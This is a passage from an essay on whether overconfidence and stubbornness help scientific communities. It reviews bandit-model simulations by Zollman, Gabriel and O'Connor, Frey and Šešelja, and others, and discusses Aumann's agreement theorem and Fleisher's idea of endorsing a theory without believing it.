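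The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in a 2010 blog post, *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, that miscalibrated people could help here. Knowledge is a public good, meaning everyone can use it whether or not they helped produce it, so individuals have too little reason to produce it. Overconfident people would put extra work into applying a new idea, and excessive skeptics into finding its flaws.

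Dai gave an example in the comments on the post. A hundred ideally rational agents each have a credence of 0.99 in some idea. Any one of them could run a check, at an expected cost of $1, that would find a flaw if the idea has one, and knowing about the flaw would be worth $10 to each agent. The check is worth 0.01 × $10, or $0.10, to the agent who runs it, so nobody will pay $1 for it, even though it is worth 100 × $0.10, or $10, to the group. An agent who irrationally had a credence of only 0.8 would expect to gain 0.2 × $10, or $2, and would run the check.

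Any credence below 0.9 would have the same effect. This agent is useful because it is too doubtful about an accepted idea, while the scientist with the 60% credence was too hopeful about a neglected one. Someone who overrates a rival program may well make both mistakes. As in the ten-person example, the mistake helps only if it is uncommon. If ten agents had a credence of 0.8 and each made the check separately, they would spend $10 for a benefit worth $10.

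Several commenters replied that the group doesn't need anyone to be wrong. Each agent could roll a die with enough sides and do the check if it rolled a one, or the agents could take turns. One commenter argued that a rational agent can do anything an irrational agent does out of false belief, because it is the best thing to do. Another thought that most individual errors were errors for the group too.

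Dai had assumed, however, that the agents could not cheaply collect taxes or enforce contracts, which makes it harder to choose who pays by a die or a rota. If they draw lots, each agent expects beforehand to pay one cent and gain ten, so all should agree to take part. But the agent who loses the draw must then pay $1 for a benefit of $0.10, and if she is selfish and nobody can hold her to the agreement, she will refuse. The example therefore supports miscalibration only in groups that can't enforce such agreements. One commenter objected that real people can coordinate, and scientists do so when they take turns reviewing one another's papers.

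A rota is a weaker answer to another of Dai's arguments. People tend to judge reasoning partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, so a person who doubts an idea is more likely to spot a flaw in the case for it. Suppose an important idea has a 0.999 probability of being true, and the group still wants several people to look for hidden flaws. A rota can make someone who accepts that figure do the work, but she may do it less well than someone who wrongly doubts the idea.

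## Transient diversity: how stubborn learners can help a simulated community

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, everyone knows from the start how promising each approach is. Real researchers mostly have to find this out by working on an approach, and if they all give up on it, they stop learning about it. They therefore face a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler choosing between two machines loses money while he tests the worse one.

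In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman borrowed a bandit model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal and applied it to science. In this model and its successors, a community does best if its members try different methods for long enough to test them and then agree on the best one. Zollman later called this transient diversity. Stubborn researchers can provide this diversity, but they can also make it last too long.

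### How a group can lose the better treatment

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers can each use an old treatment or a new one. Their credences that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but each test gives a mildly unfavorable result, one that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. After the four share their results, Bayes's rule lowers their credences to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All of them now prefer the old treatment, and because working on it provides no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

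None of the four reasoned badly. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have been 56%, and she would have run another test. Even after hearing both results, she would have continued if her initial credence had been above 69%. Less communication or more initial confidence would therefore have led to another test of the new treatment.

Zollman simulated thousands of research communities to test the effect of communication. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of the two people beside her. In a "wheel", one member of the ring also exchanges results with everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everything. Communities arranged in a cycle found the better method most often, and those in a complete network found it least often. This is now called the Zollman effect. It happens because a run of bad luck with the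 better method discourages only a few people in a sparse network, while others keep testing it. When only one researcher was still using the better method, she was almost three times as likely to abandon it by the next round in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable six-person network.

### Two methods that are almost equally good

Zollman published a more general model in 2010, in which researchers are unsure how well either method works. Method B succeeds in 50% of trials and method A in 49.9%, but the researchers don't know these rates.

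1. Each researcher starts with random beliefs about how often each method succeeds.
2. She chooses the method that she expects to succeed more often and runs 1,000 trials of it.
3. She shares the result with her neighbors in the network.
4. She revises her beliefs using her own result and those of her neighbors.
5. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 for 10,000 rounds. The community succeeds if everyone ends up preferring B.

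The researchers are myopic, meaning they never test the method they like less just to learn about it. Zollman thought this was fairly realistic, because science rewards current success and every researcher would rather leave the exploring to others.

A researcher's beliefs about each method take the form of a beta distribution, which spreads her credence over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of past successes and failures, and her best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). If she then sees *s* successes in *n* trials, she adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β, so her new estimate is

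(α + *s*)/(α + β + *n*).

The two methods are very hard to tell apart. In 1,000 trials, chance typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is sixteen times the real difference. Researchers would need about two million trials of each method to distinguish the difference clearly from chance.

In the basic version, the starting values of α and β are random numbers between 0 and 4, so a single round of results far outweighs them. Suppose a researcher starts with α = β = 2 for method B, and B succeeds in only 480 of its first 1,000 trials. A result at least that bad happens about one time in nine. Her estimate of B falls to 482/1,004, or 48%. If everyone else sees the same result and moves to A, their estimates of A will settle near 49.9% while their estimates of B stay at about 48%, so the community will probably never return to B, the better method.

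If the researchers instead overrated B, they would keep using it, and the results would gradually bring their estimate down to 50%. So in this model, undue optimism about a method disappears with use, as long as every trial gives a clear result, while undue pessimism can last forever. This is part of why a bias toward one's own approach can help.

With these weak priors, the results matched the 2007 results. The cycle was the most reliable network, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also checked every possible network of up to six people, and networks with more links did worse on average.

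### What strong priors add

Larger starting values of α and β make a researcher slower to change her mind. Three researchers who all begin with an estimate of 50% will react differently to the same 8 successes in 12 trials:

| Starting α and β | New estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12/20 = 60% |
| 10 and 10 | 18/32 ≈ 56% |
| 50 and 50 | 58/112 ≈ 52% |

Zollman used this feature to test Popper's claim that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism. He took a cycle, a wheel and a complete network, each with seven people, and raised the upper limit on the random starting values of α and β. With a limit of 1,000, the results were much the same as before. Near 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, though slightly worse than the cycle had done with weak priors. As he raised the limit further, up to 7,000, the order reversed, and the complete network became by far the best because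 its reliability rose while that of the other two fell.

The complete network had been failing because its members learned too quickly, so one bad round could lead everyone to abandon a method. Strong priors prevented this, and because the members still saw every result, the evidence eventually outweighed those priors.

In the cycle, the evidence arrived too slowly to do that. Two researchers might both start out believing that method A works 75% of the time. If one has α = 3 and β = 1, a single round of 1,000 trials of A will, on average, bring her estimate down to 50%. If the other has α = 6,000 and β = 2,000, she needs two million trials. In a seven-person cycle, she sees at most 3,000 trials a round, compared with 7,000 in the complete network. She also needs evidence about B, which she can get only from her two neighbors, and she gets none if they also prefer A. Many of these communities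 still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, and Zollman counted them as failures. Dogmatism and poor communication can each help a community, but together they make its disagreements last too long.

Strong priors represent overprecision, one of the three kinds of overconfidence that Moore and Healy distinguished. The researcher with α = 6,000 and β = 2,000 behaves as if she had already seen 8,000 trials when she has seen none. The model also includes some overestimation. Each researcher picks the method her random beliefs favor, so about three in four start out overestimating their chosen method's success rate, putting it above 50%. This is equally true when priors are weak. Strong priors help by making the error last, so the benefit comes from overprecision.

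### Ignoring unwelcome results

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust information that fits what one already believes. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) adds it to Zollman's model. The simulated researchers start with weak priors but don't accept every result their colleagues share.

When a result arrives, the researcher works out how probable it was under her current beliefs, which Gabriel and O'Connor call λ. She then accepts the result with probability λ*ᵗ*, where *t* measures the strength of her bias, and otherwise ignores it. If *t* is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25, 32% of the time when *t* is 0.5, and 18% of the time when *t* is 0.75. She always accepts her own results.

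This bias made groups more accurate. In a later version, *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) simulated fully connected groups of three to eleven people, with 1,000 groups for each setting. The share of groups that agreed on the better method was between 50% and 90% and rose as *t* increased from 0 to 0.75. Researchers who preferred B needed more bad results before they abandoned it, so groups usually tested both methods for longer, and they also took longer to agree. All unbiased groups had reached a consensus by round 10,000, but at the highest level of bias a few per cent still hadn't by round 30,000.

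The bias in this model is less selective than its name suggests. Suppose *t* is 0.5, a researcher is practically certain that a method succeeds half the time, and a colleague reports exactly 500 successes in 1,000 trials. No result could fit her beliefs better, but she accepts the report 16% of the time, because the probability of getting exactly 500 successes is about 2.5%. She would accept a report of 460 successes about 3% of the time. She favors results that fit her beliefs, but she ignores most of her colleagues' data regardless of the result. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reduced communication, which already helped in Zollman's simulations.

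Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version that avoids this problem. In it, a researcher decides whether to accept a result based only on which method it favors and how likely she thinks that method is to be better. If she is 70% confident in B and *t* is 0.5, she accepts 84% of the results that favor B and 55% of those that favor A. More biased groups were still more accurate, so the benefit doesn't depend on people ignoring nearly everything they hear. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, found a similar benefit in a different bandit model, whose agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

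This kind of confirmation bias is close to overprecision, because the researcher changes her beliefs too little when other people's evidence contradicts them. It also involves a little overplacement, since she trusts her own experiments more than equally good ones by her colleagues. But unlike the scientist in the opening example, she doesn't start with an inflated opinion of her own program.

### When disagreement becomes permanent

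In the simulations described so far, a biased researcher always has some chance of accepting an unwelcome result. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a stricter rule, under which she rejects every result with a probability below a fixed cutoff.

The difference between the two rules can be large. Suppose a researcher is practically certain that B succeeds only 46% of the time, and a colleague reports 500 successes in 1,000 trials. Given her belief, the probability of that result is about 0.1%. Under the first rule, with *t* at 0.5, she accepts about one such report in thirty. Each one she accepts makes her a little more likely to accept the next, so she can eventually change her mind. Under the second rule, with a cutoff of 1%, she rejects every such report, so no number of them will change her mind.

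Under the stricter rule, some communities split permanently into a group that preferred A and a group that preferred B. As the cutoff rose, both correct and incorrect agreement became less common, and at the highest cutoffs the communities almost always split. Gabriel and O'Connor also counted how many individuals ended up with the right belief, since a divided community still contains some people who are right. Compared with no bias, a fairly low cutoff sometimes increased that number slightly, but a high cutoff reduced it.

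Zollman reached a similar conclusion with another model of biased scientists, which he described in the abstract of a talk at the London School of Economics. A biased community could outperform an unbiased one, but small changes in its social structure could turn it "from being excellent to being abysmal". This makes stubbornness hard to use in practice, because the amount that helps one community may ruin another whose members communicate a little differently.

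### Preferring one's own solution

The simulation closest to overconfidence in the everyday sense comes from Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*. It gave teams of 100 simulated people a problem whose solutions consist of 20 yes-or-no choices. There are more than a million possible combinations, each with a score between 0 and 1. In the simple version, each choice affects the score separately, so people can find the best solution by improving one choice at a time. In the complex version, the effect of each choice depends on ten others. People can then get stuck with a mediocre solution that no single change would improve, as on Pöyhönen's more realistic landscape.

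In each round, a team member looks at the solutions of her four neighbors. If any of them beats her own, she copies the best one. Otherwise she changes one of her own choices at random and keeps the change if it raises her score. Boroomand and Smaldino then added superiority bias, which means she copies a neighbor only if his score exceeds hers by more than a certain margin. The margin varies from person to person. Someone with a score of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2 will ignore a neighbor who has 0.65 and keep experimenting with her own solution, but will copy one who has 0.75.

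On complex problems, teams with more superiority bias found better solutions, because their members worked on different solutions for longer and had more chances to find a very good one. Without the bias, a fairly good solution quickly spread through the whole team, and the members stopped looking elsewhere. Biased teams also took longer to agree and used more resources, which Boroomand and Smaldino measured by counting the changes that members tried. On simple problems, the bias slowed agreement and used more resources without improving the result. When the researchers reversed the bias, so that members overrated their neighbors' solutions, the members mostly copied one another and the team settled quickly.

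This bias is a form of overplacement, since each person ranks her own solution too high relative to other people's. It keeps the team from converging on one solution too soon.

But the result doesn't depend on the false belief. Boroomand and Smaldino point out that their team members might judge every solution correctly and still hesitate to switch because switching is costly or risky. The simulation would be the same. Teams also did better on complex problems when their members took more risks and changed up to five choices at once, which doesn't require anyone to overrate her own work.

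### The price in time

All these methods of preserving variety slow a community down on hard problems. In Zollman's 2007 study, the six-person networks differed by less than ten percentage points in how often they found the better method, but the slowest network took several times as long as the fastest. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, lists "unreasonably" strong opinions and confirmation bias among the ways to maintain variety, and says that whether the delay is worth it depends on the problem. The benefit also largely disappears when the problem is easy, a point Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) made about sparse networks in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

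The bandit simulations understate the harm of delay because they mainly measure how many communities end up with the right method, not how many successes researchers lose along the way. When the success rates are 50% and 49.9%, a researcher who uses the worse method loses an average of one success per round of 1,000 trials. Suppose that stubbornness makes each researcher spend an extra 500 rounds on the worse method, but raises the community's chance of settling on the better one by five percentage points. Each researcher loses an average of 500 successes during the delay and afterwards gains an average of 0.05 per round, so it takes 10,000 more rounds to make up the loss. If the community won't use the method for that long, it would do better to settle quickly and accept a higher risk of being wrong.

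## Robustness: how far the simulation results hold under other assumptions

Zollman's simulated researchers worked in groups of ten or fewer, and the two methods they compared differed in success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. If his results held only for numbers like these, we could learn little about real science from them. Other researchers have therefore changed the numbers, and later the assumptions behind the model. The case for limiting communication turned out to be weak outside a narrow range of conditions. The case for stubbornness has held up better, but fewer people have tested it, and in one quite different model most of the benefit disappears.

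### When sparse communication stops helping

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, with communities of 4 to 100 people and a better method that succeeded 50.1% to 70% of the time. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times and compared the sparse cycle with the complete network.

With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the Zollman effect is less than two percentage points when the better method succeeds 51% of the time, and zero when it succeeds 52.5% of the time or more. The effect disappears because chance is less likely to mislead researchers when the difference between the methods is larger. If five of the ten are testing the better method, chance typically moves the success rate in their 5,000 trials by about 0.7 percentage points. That is seven times the difference between 50% and 50.1%, so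 one bad round can easily mislead everybody, but it is less than a third of the difference between 50% and 52.5%, so misleading rounds are rare there and even the complete network hardly ever fails.

Larger communities also make the problem easier. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The cycle did so in every run, an improvement of less than one percentage point, but took an average of 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

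The benefit of sparse communication grew when researchers ran fewer trials per round, because small batches of data mislead more often. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that it helps only when inquiry is difficult, meaning that the methods are almost equally good, there are few researchers and each batch of data is small. This implies, oddly, that scientists should share less data just when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues thought other remedies were better, such as requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory, or having "more stubborn or exploratory agents" who keep investigating both theories even when one looks worse.

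These critics of the Zollman effect therefore favor stubbornness, at least as they describe it. But they did not simulate stubborn researchers, and the people they had in mind keep testing both theories, whereas an overconfident scientist keeps testing her own. Their results also show that in the complete network of 100 people, stubbornness could raise the success rate by at most 0.88 percentage points, and it would probably still take extra time.

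### Making researchers slower to switch

Zollman found that strong priors make the complete network more reliable and the cycle less reliable. The result for the cycle depends on when he stopped the simulation. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja point out that if the runs last long enough, every network settles on the better method, because strong priors keep both methods in use until the evidence is clear. On this reading, combining stubbornness with poor communication causes delay rather than permanent error, though the delay may still matter to a community that needs an answer soon.

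In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) also rebuilt Zollman's model to make it more like real research. Their companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, describes four changes.

1. Success rates change as research goes on. They start at 50% and 49.9%. Every 100 rounds, the better method's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance toward 100%, and the worse method's rate moves a thousandth of the distance toward zero. At that pace, the rates after 10,000 rounds are about 55% and 45%.
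2. Researchers learn from criticism. When a researcher hears that the rival method did better than she expected, her own method's success rate takes another small step in the direction it was already going.
3. Researchers have "rational inertia". They switch only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
4. Researchers treat similar methods as equally good. A rival counts as better only if its estimated success rate is at least ten percentage points higher.

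Frey and Šešelja included the first change in all their simulations and switched the others on and off. The two methods' success rates drift apart, so every community eventually finds the better one. The researchers therefore measured how long this took.

The cycle network beat the complete network only when researchers had neither inertia nor the ten-point margin. With either one, the complete network did as well or better. Inertia also shortened the periods when a whole community worked on the worse method, sometimes more than changing the network did. With the ten-point margin, no community moved entirely to the worse method.

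This is good evidence that being slow to switch methods is useful, since it helped even where everyone saw all the results. But the researchers did not have to be overconfident. A researcher with inertia revises her beliefs correctly but may spend nine rounds working on a method she thinks is worse. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* that a scientist can have inertia toward a theory after losing confidence in it. A modest amount of inertia was enough. Ten rounds are 10,000 trials, whereas a researcher with very strong priors in Zollman's model might need two million trials to change her mind.

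### Theories made of arguments

In a bandit model, a community that abandons the better method learns nothing more about it. Real research often doesn't work this way, because someone working on one theory may discover a fact that only the rival theory can explain. AnneMarie Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Christian Straßer built a model in which researchers can make such discoveries.

Each theory in their model is a branching set of arguments, and each argument stands for a hypothesis with some evidence behind it. Researchers explore the arguments one by one. They may find that a study from the rival theory undermines one of their own hypotheses, which gives their theory an anomaly. If they later find a result that undermines that study, the hypothesis is safe again until someone finds an answer to the new result. Only one theory can be defended against every attack, and the community succeeds if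 everyone ends up working on it.

Šešelja (2022) reports in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* that communication helped in this model under a variety of conditions. Researchers who heard from few colleagues could miss the studies that found problems with a theory, and so think it had none. Researchers also kept learning about the rival theory while working on their own theory, so those who left the best theory still learned about it.

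Borg and colleagues also tested caution in the same model. Cautious researchers switched theories only after preferring the rival for the equivalent of ten weeks, or only if the rival was ahead by a certain margin. Caution helped fully connected communities when researchers preferred the theory with the most successfully defended arguments. It made no difference or did harm when they judged theories by the number of anomalies, or by that number relative to the theory's size. Variety was clearly linked to success only when researchers judged theories by their defended arguments.

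A likely reason is that a theory gains defended arguments as more people work on it, so it can look better just because it is popular. Caution then gives a less popular theory time to develop. Researchers who judge theories by counting anomalies are less influenced by this growth, so they need caution less. If this is right, the value of stubbornness depends partly on how a field judges its theories, which the bandit models don't include.

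### What counts as communication

Simulations also disagree because their designers mean different things by communication. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared three kinds of communication under the same conditions. Ten researchers tried to work out whether a hypothesis was true (it always was), each running one test per round for 100 rounds. After each round, researchers in one group shared their results, those in a second averaged their degrees of belief with their neighbors', and those in a third told one another only "yes" or "no". A fourth group did not communicate.

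When everyone interpreted the evidence correctly, groups that shared results were the most accurate, followed by groups that averaged their beliefs and then groups that did not communicate. Groups that exchanged only yes-or-no statements did worst, and sometimes every member of such a group became convinced that the hypothesis was false. This happened when a few unlucky early tests led some members to say "no". Their neighbors counted each "no" as new evidence, and the repeated statements soon outweighed the real tests.

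Assaad also gave each researcher a random bias for or against the hypothesis. When the evidence was weak, sharing results became worse than not communicating. If tests are right only 51% of the time, a favorable result should multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. A researcher with the strongest negative bias multiplies them by about 0.94, so she treats even a favorable result as slight evidence against the hypothesis. Every result her colleagues send then makes her more certain of something false. Averaging worked best in these cases because the biases were independent and tended to cancel out.

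These simulations can't show whether stubbornness keeps researchers working on a promising approach, because every researcher tests the hypothesis in every round, whatever she believes. But they show that bias can make shared evidence harmful instead of helpful. The stubborn researchers in Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations ignored some unwelcome results, which is a milder fault than taking them as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

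### Where different models agree

Despite these disagreements, many models suggest that variety helps. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino and colleagues (2024) reviewed six families of models, including bandit problems, landscapes of good and bad solutions, and models of how organizations learn. They argue that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer improves the one it finally agrees on but delays agreement. In James March's 1991 model, for example, a firm's beliefs became more accurate when its members were slower to adopt them. In another model, people combine ingredients into increasingly effective medicines. Small groups that met only occasionally did better than one large group, because each small group could develop a different recipe before the recipes were combined.

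The simulations agree more on the benefits of variety than on those of stubbornness. The review cites three models of "behavioral inertia", which means refusing a solution unless it is much better than one's own. Two are Gabriel and O'Connor's simulation of confirmation bias and Boroomand and Smaldino's of superiority bias. In the third, populations adapted better when their members could keep an existing strategy instead of always copying or inventing one. Variety can also come from copying errors, different starting points or different ways of searching, none of which requires anyone to be overconfident. Several studies found that efficient networks work better than sparse ones once something else keeps a group varied, so the benefits of different sources of variety do not simply add up.

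In one model in the review, by Wu, a dominant group ignored evidence from a marginalized group, which used evidence from both. Compared with a population without this bias, the marginalized group was more likely to reach the correct belief and the dominant group was less likely to. This suggests that people who discount their colleagues' evidence maintain variety that helps others but not themselves.

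All six families assume that people can compare solutions directly and agree on which is better. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) drops that assumption. Its simulated scientists experiment on an artificial world and build theories, which are small neural networks. They can see how well a theory fits their data (its perceived success) but not how well it describes the world (its actual success). They also copy parts of one another's theories, and a setting called success bias controls how strongly they prefer theories that appear best.

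In 2,301 simulations, scientists overestimated their theories even when they never copied anyone, and they did so more as problems became more complex. Success bias made the worst quarter of theories better (a correlation of 0.36) and the best quarter worse (−0.57), while the average hardly changed. Scientists with poor theories replaced them with better ones, but everyone's predictions grew more alike, and fewer scientists explored ideas that might have led to something new. Louis and Dubova then searched for the settings that maximized perceived success. The resulting communities looked more successful than 81% of communities with random settings, but their theories performed better than those of only 32%.

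This supports the claim that a community can suffer when its members converge on the option that looks best, in a model that isn't a bandit problem. It doesn't show that overconfidence would help. The scientists in this model already overrated their theories but still copied one another. Those without success bias copied more or less at random instead of keeping their own theories. All the scientists in a given simulation had the same success bias, so Louis and Dubova could not test the effect of a stubborn minority.

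The results also don't settle whether success bias is bad overall. Losing the best theories is a concern in a field that needs one excellent theory, but it might be an acceptable trade in a field that mainly needs to avoid disasters. AI alignment may have both needs, because one very good method could solve much of the problem and using one bad method could do great harm.

### From possible to actual

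Šešelja distinguishes three kinds of explanation that a simulation can offer. The weakest shows that one thing could cause another, but not under what conditions. A stronger kind states the conditions, although nobody may know whether any real community meets them. The strongest explains a real case that is known to meet them. On her account, Zollman's work on communication began as the first kind, and later studies have moved it toward the second. Rapid communication can lead a community to abandon the better hypothesis if the inquiry is difficult, nothing else maintains variety, and work on one hypothesis reveals nothing about the other.

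Stubborn researchers, who are slow to switch approaches, can make a community more accurate if the problem is difficult, the variety of approaches would otherwise disappear too soon, and work on one approach reveals little about the others. Evidence must also be able to change their minds eventually, and the community must have time to wait. Simulations helped identify these conditions, but only studies of real fields can show where they hold.

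Frey and Šešelja argue that showing something is merely possible has little value, and illustrate this with a joke from the economist Paul Pfleiderer. A model that leaves out liver disease, job loss and drunk driving could show that people should drink alcohol whenever they are awake. That conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but it is useless for deciding how much to drink.

They therefore compared their model with a real case that Zollman had used. In the 1950s, medical researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers after a large study wrongly reported that the human stomach contains no bacteria, and they returned to the idea some thirty years later. Zollman had suggested that things might have gone better if the study had been less widely known or if more researchers had held extreme beliefs.

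Frey and Šešelja looked for runs in which everyone worked on the wrong theory for a time, but for less than a third of the run, as in the real history. This happened in about 7% of runs with a cycle network and 0.6% of runs with a complete network. They concluded that wide communication was probably not to blame, and that too little criticism or caution was a more likely cause. They called this a first step, partly because they had not yet matched the size of the community or the length of a round to the real case. They had also not examined extreme prior beliefs, so their test does not show whether more overconfident researchers would have saved the bacterial theory.

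## Overconfidence, differing priors and pursuit without belief

Strong priors, ignoring unwelcome results and slowness to switch methods can each keep a simulated research community varied, so it isn't obvious that the benefit comes from overconfidence itself.

### Three agendas

Suppose thirty researchers work on one problem, ten trained in each of three agendas. On the evidence, agenda A has a 10% chance of succeeding, B 8% and C 5%, and the three succeed or fail independently. Ten people are enough to give an agenda its full chance of success. Each researcher works on whichever agenda she thinks most likely to succeed. The table lists credences in A, B and C, in that order, as percentages.

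| | Trained in A | Trained in B | Trained in C | Number on A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate credences | 10, 8, 5 | 10, 8, 5 | 10, 8, 5 | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| Everything tripled | 30, 24, 15 | 30, 24, 15 | 30, 24, 15 | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| Own agenda tripled | 30, 8, 5 | 10, 24, 5 | 10, 8, 15 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
| Differing priors | 16, 6, 3 | 8, 13, 4 | 6, 5, 8 | 10 / 10 / 10 |

If everyone works on A, the community has a 10% chance of solving the problem. If the researchers split evenly, the chance is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95), or about 21%. Tripling every credence would make every researcher more hopeful but wouldn't change what anyone works on, because A would still look most promising.

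Researchers spread out across agendas if each inflates only their own agenda's chances, but the weaker the agenda, the more they have to inflate them. Those trained in B must overestimate its chances by more than a quarter before they will stay with it, and those trained in C must overestimate C's chances by more than a factor of two. Those trained in A would have worked on A anyway, so the community gains nothing from their error.

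Differing priors produce the same even split, with the advantage that a funder who averaged the credences of all thirty researchers would get the right figures of 10%, 8% and 5%. If each group had instead tripled its credence in its own agenda, the funder would get about 17%, 13% and 8%, and would overvalue every agenda by two-thirds.

But the researchers in the last row also rate their own agendas about 60% above the stated chances. If the evidence supports exactly 10%, 8% and 5%, they are all overconfident, and their errors cancel out only by luck. They are not overconfident if they have seen different evidence, or if the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

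### When researchers can reasonably disagree

Suppose a researcher trained in C has an unpublished result that is three times as likely if C will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes's rule, her credence that C will succeed rises from 5% to about 14%, so she is right to prefer C to A. A colleague who knows only the published evidence might wrongly call her overconfident.

But this kind of disagreement ends when she publishes. Her colleagues then also reach 14%, and all thirty researchers move to C. Private evidence keeps a community varied only while it is unpublished, or if it is hard to put into a paper, like a feel for which experiments are about to work.

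She may not even need to publish. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem, which applies to two people who start from the same prior and revise it by Bayes's rule. If their current credences in some claim are common knowledge (each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on), those credences must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never show it to each other. A credence is a clue to the evidence behind it, so if the researcher announces that she gives C 14%, a colleague who trusts her reasoning can infer that she has seen something encouraging.

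Aumann's theorem therefore rules out an open and lasting disagreement that rests on private evidence alone. The theorem assumes a common prior, so it doesn't rule out disagreement that rests on different priors. Real researchers also doubt one another's reasoning. If the people working on A think that the people working on C are fooling themselves, they won't treat those researchers' high credence in C as evidence.

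Subjective Bayesians think different priors can all be reasonable, and Kuhn's remark that scientists weigh accuracy and simplicity differently suggests where such differences might come from. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* simulates scientists who hold different standards. They did best when they communicated constantly and reported every approach they found, including those they thought worthless, because an approach that one scientist rejected could be what another was looking for. Scientists can keep different standards even after communication has given them all the same evidence. But the simulation measured success by each scientist's own standards, so we can't infer from it whether such a community is more likely to find the truth.

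Many epistemologists would still want the researchers in the last row of the table to bring their views closer together. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) describes the standard case for this view, called conciliationism. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic look at a restaurant bill, and one works out that each owes $43 while the other gets $45. At least one is wrong, and neither has reason to think it is the other, so both should become less confident.

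Philosophers of science, on the other hand, often defend researchers who hold firm. Cocchiaro and Trpin think both sides have good arguments and the right response depends on the case. Holding firm makes more sense when more research is coming. If two teams disagree about what causes a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own hypothesis until more evidence comes in, because they could settle early on the wrong answer.

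The example of the two teams is about what they should do next, though. Each team could become much less confident in its own explanation and still keep testing it.

### Working on a theory without believing it

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* gives the fullest account of how a scientist might pursue a hypothesis without believing it. In its main example, Ellie is an entomologist who studies a brightly colored moth. Most of her colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. But hardly anyone is working on a new hypothesis, that the moths use the colors to signal to one another, so she takes it up. She defends it against objections, sticks with it for years and sometimes asserts in print that it is true. Outside her work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

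Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". A researcher who endorses a theory is disposed to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it and stays committed to it through setbacks. To endorse a theory, she must not know that it is false, and she must aim to help inquiry go well. Endorsement applies only within her field, so Ellie can say something different at home.

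Endorsement differs from belief mainly in what makes it rational. It is irrational to believe something that one thinks is more likely false than true, but Fleisher argues that it can be rational to endorse it. Ellie may endorse the signaling hypothesis partly because few people are working on it, even though that doesn't make the hypothesis more probable. In the three-agenda example, ten researchers could endorse C while giving it a credence of 5%. The community would get its 21% chance without anyone having a false belief about the odds.

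Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that assertions like Ellie's are a normal part of science, though they may seem dishonest. Journals have to publish conflicting results if researchers are to divide up the work, and many of those results will turn out to be wrong. A scientist who knows how often surprising findings fail can hardly be confident in her own. If journals accepted only what authors believed, authors would have to be ignorant of that failure rate or think themselves exempt from it, and Dang and Bright write that "false ideology or absurd arrogance should not be a prerequisite for inquiry".

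They suggest a looser rule. A scientist may put forward a conclusion if her own study, together with the literature her field expects her to have read, would justify it. They apply this rule only to claims that scientists make to one another. Scientists advising policymakers, as in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, have to meet a stricter standard.

Dang and Bright's historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of pairs of particles, although most of the evidence favored a kind of wave. His chief critic, Charles Barkla, used lower-energy X-rays, which behaved more like waves, while Bragg's rays behaved more like particles. According to Dang and Bright, physicists learned that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy only because the two men had reached such different results. In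 1910 Bragg wrote privately to a colleague that he did not want to press his theory unduly or be dogmatic about it.

The letter is weaker evidence for pursuit without belief than it first appears. Bragg wrote it three years into the dispute, and it doesn't show what he believed in 1907. In the same letter he called his theory "the best model to be devised at present". He may not have believed it outright, but he seems to have ranked it above its rivals when the evidence overall didn't favor it. That is overplacement, the kind of overconfidence that keeps researchers on separate agendas in the three-agenda example.

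### Simulations that separate belief from work

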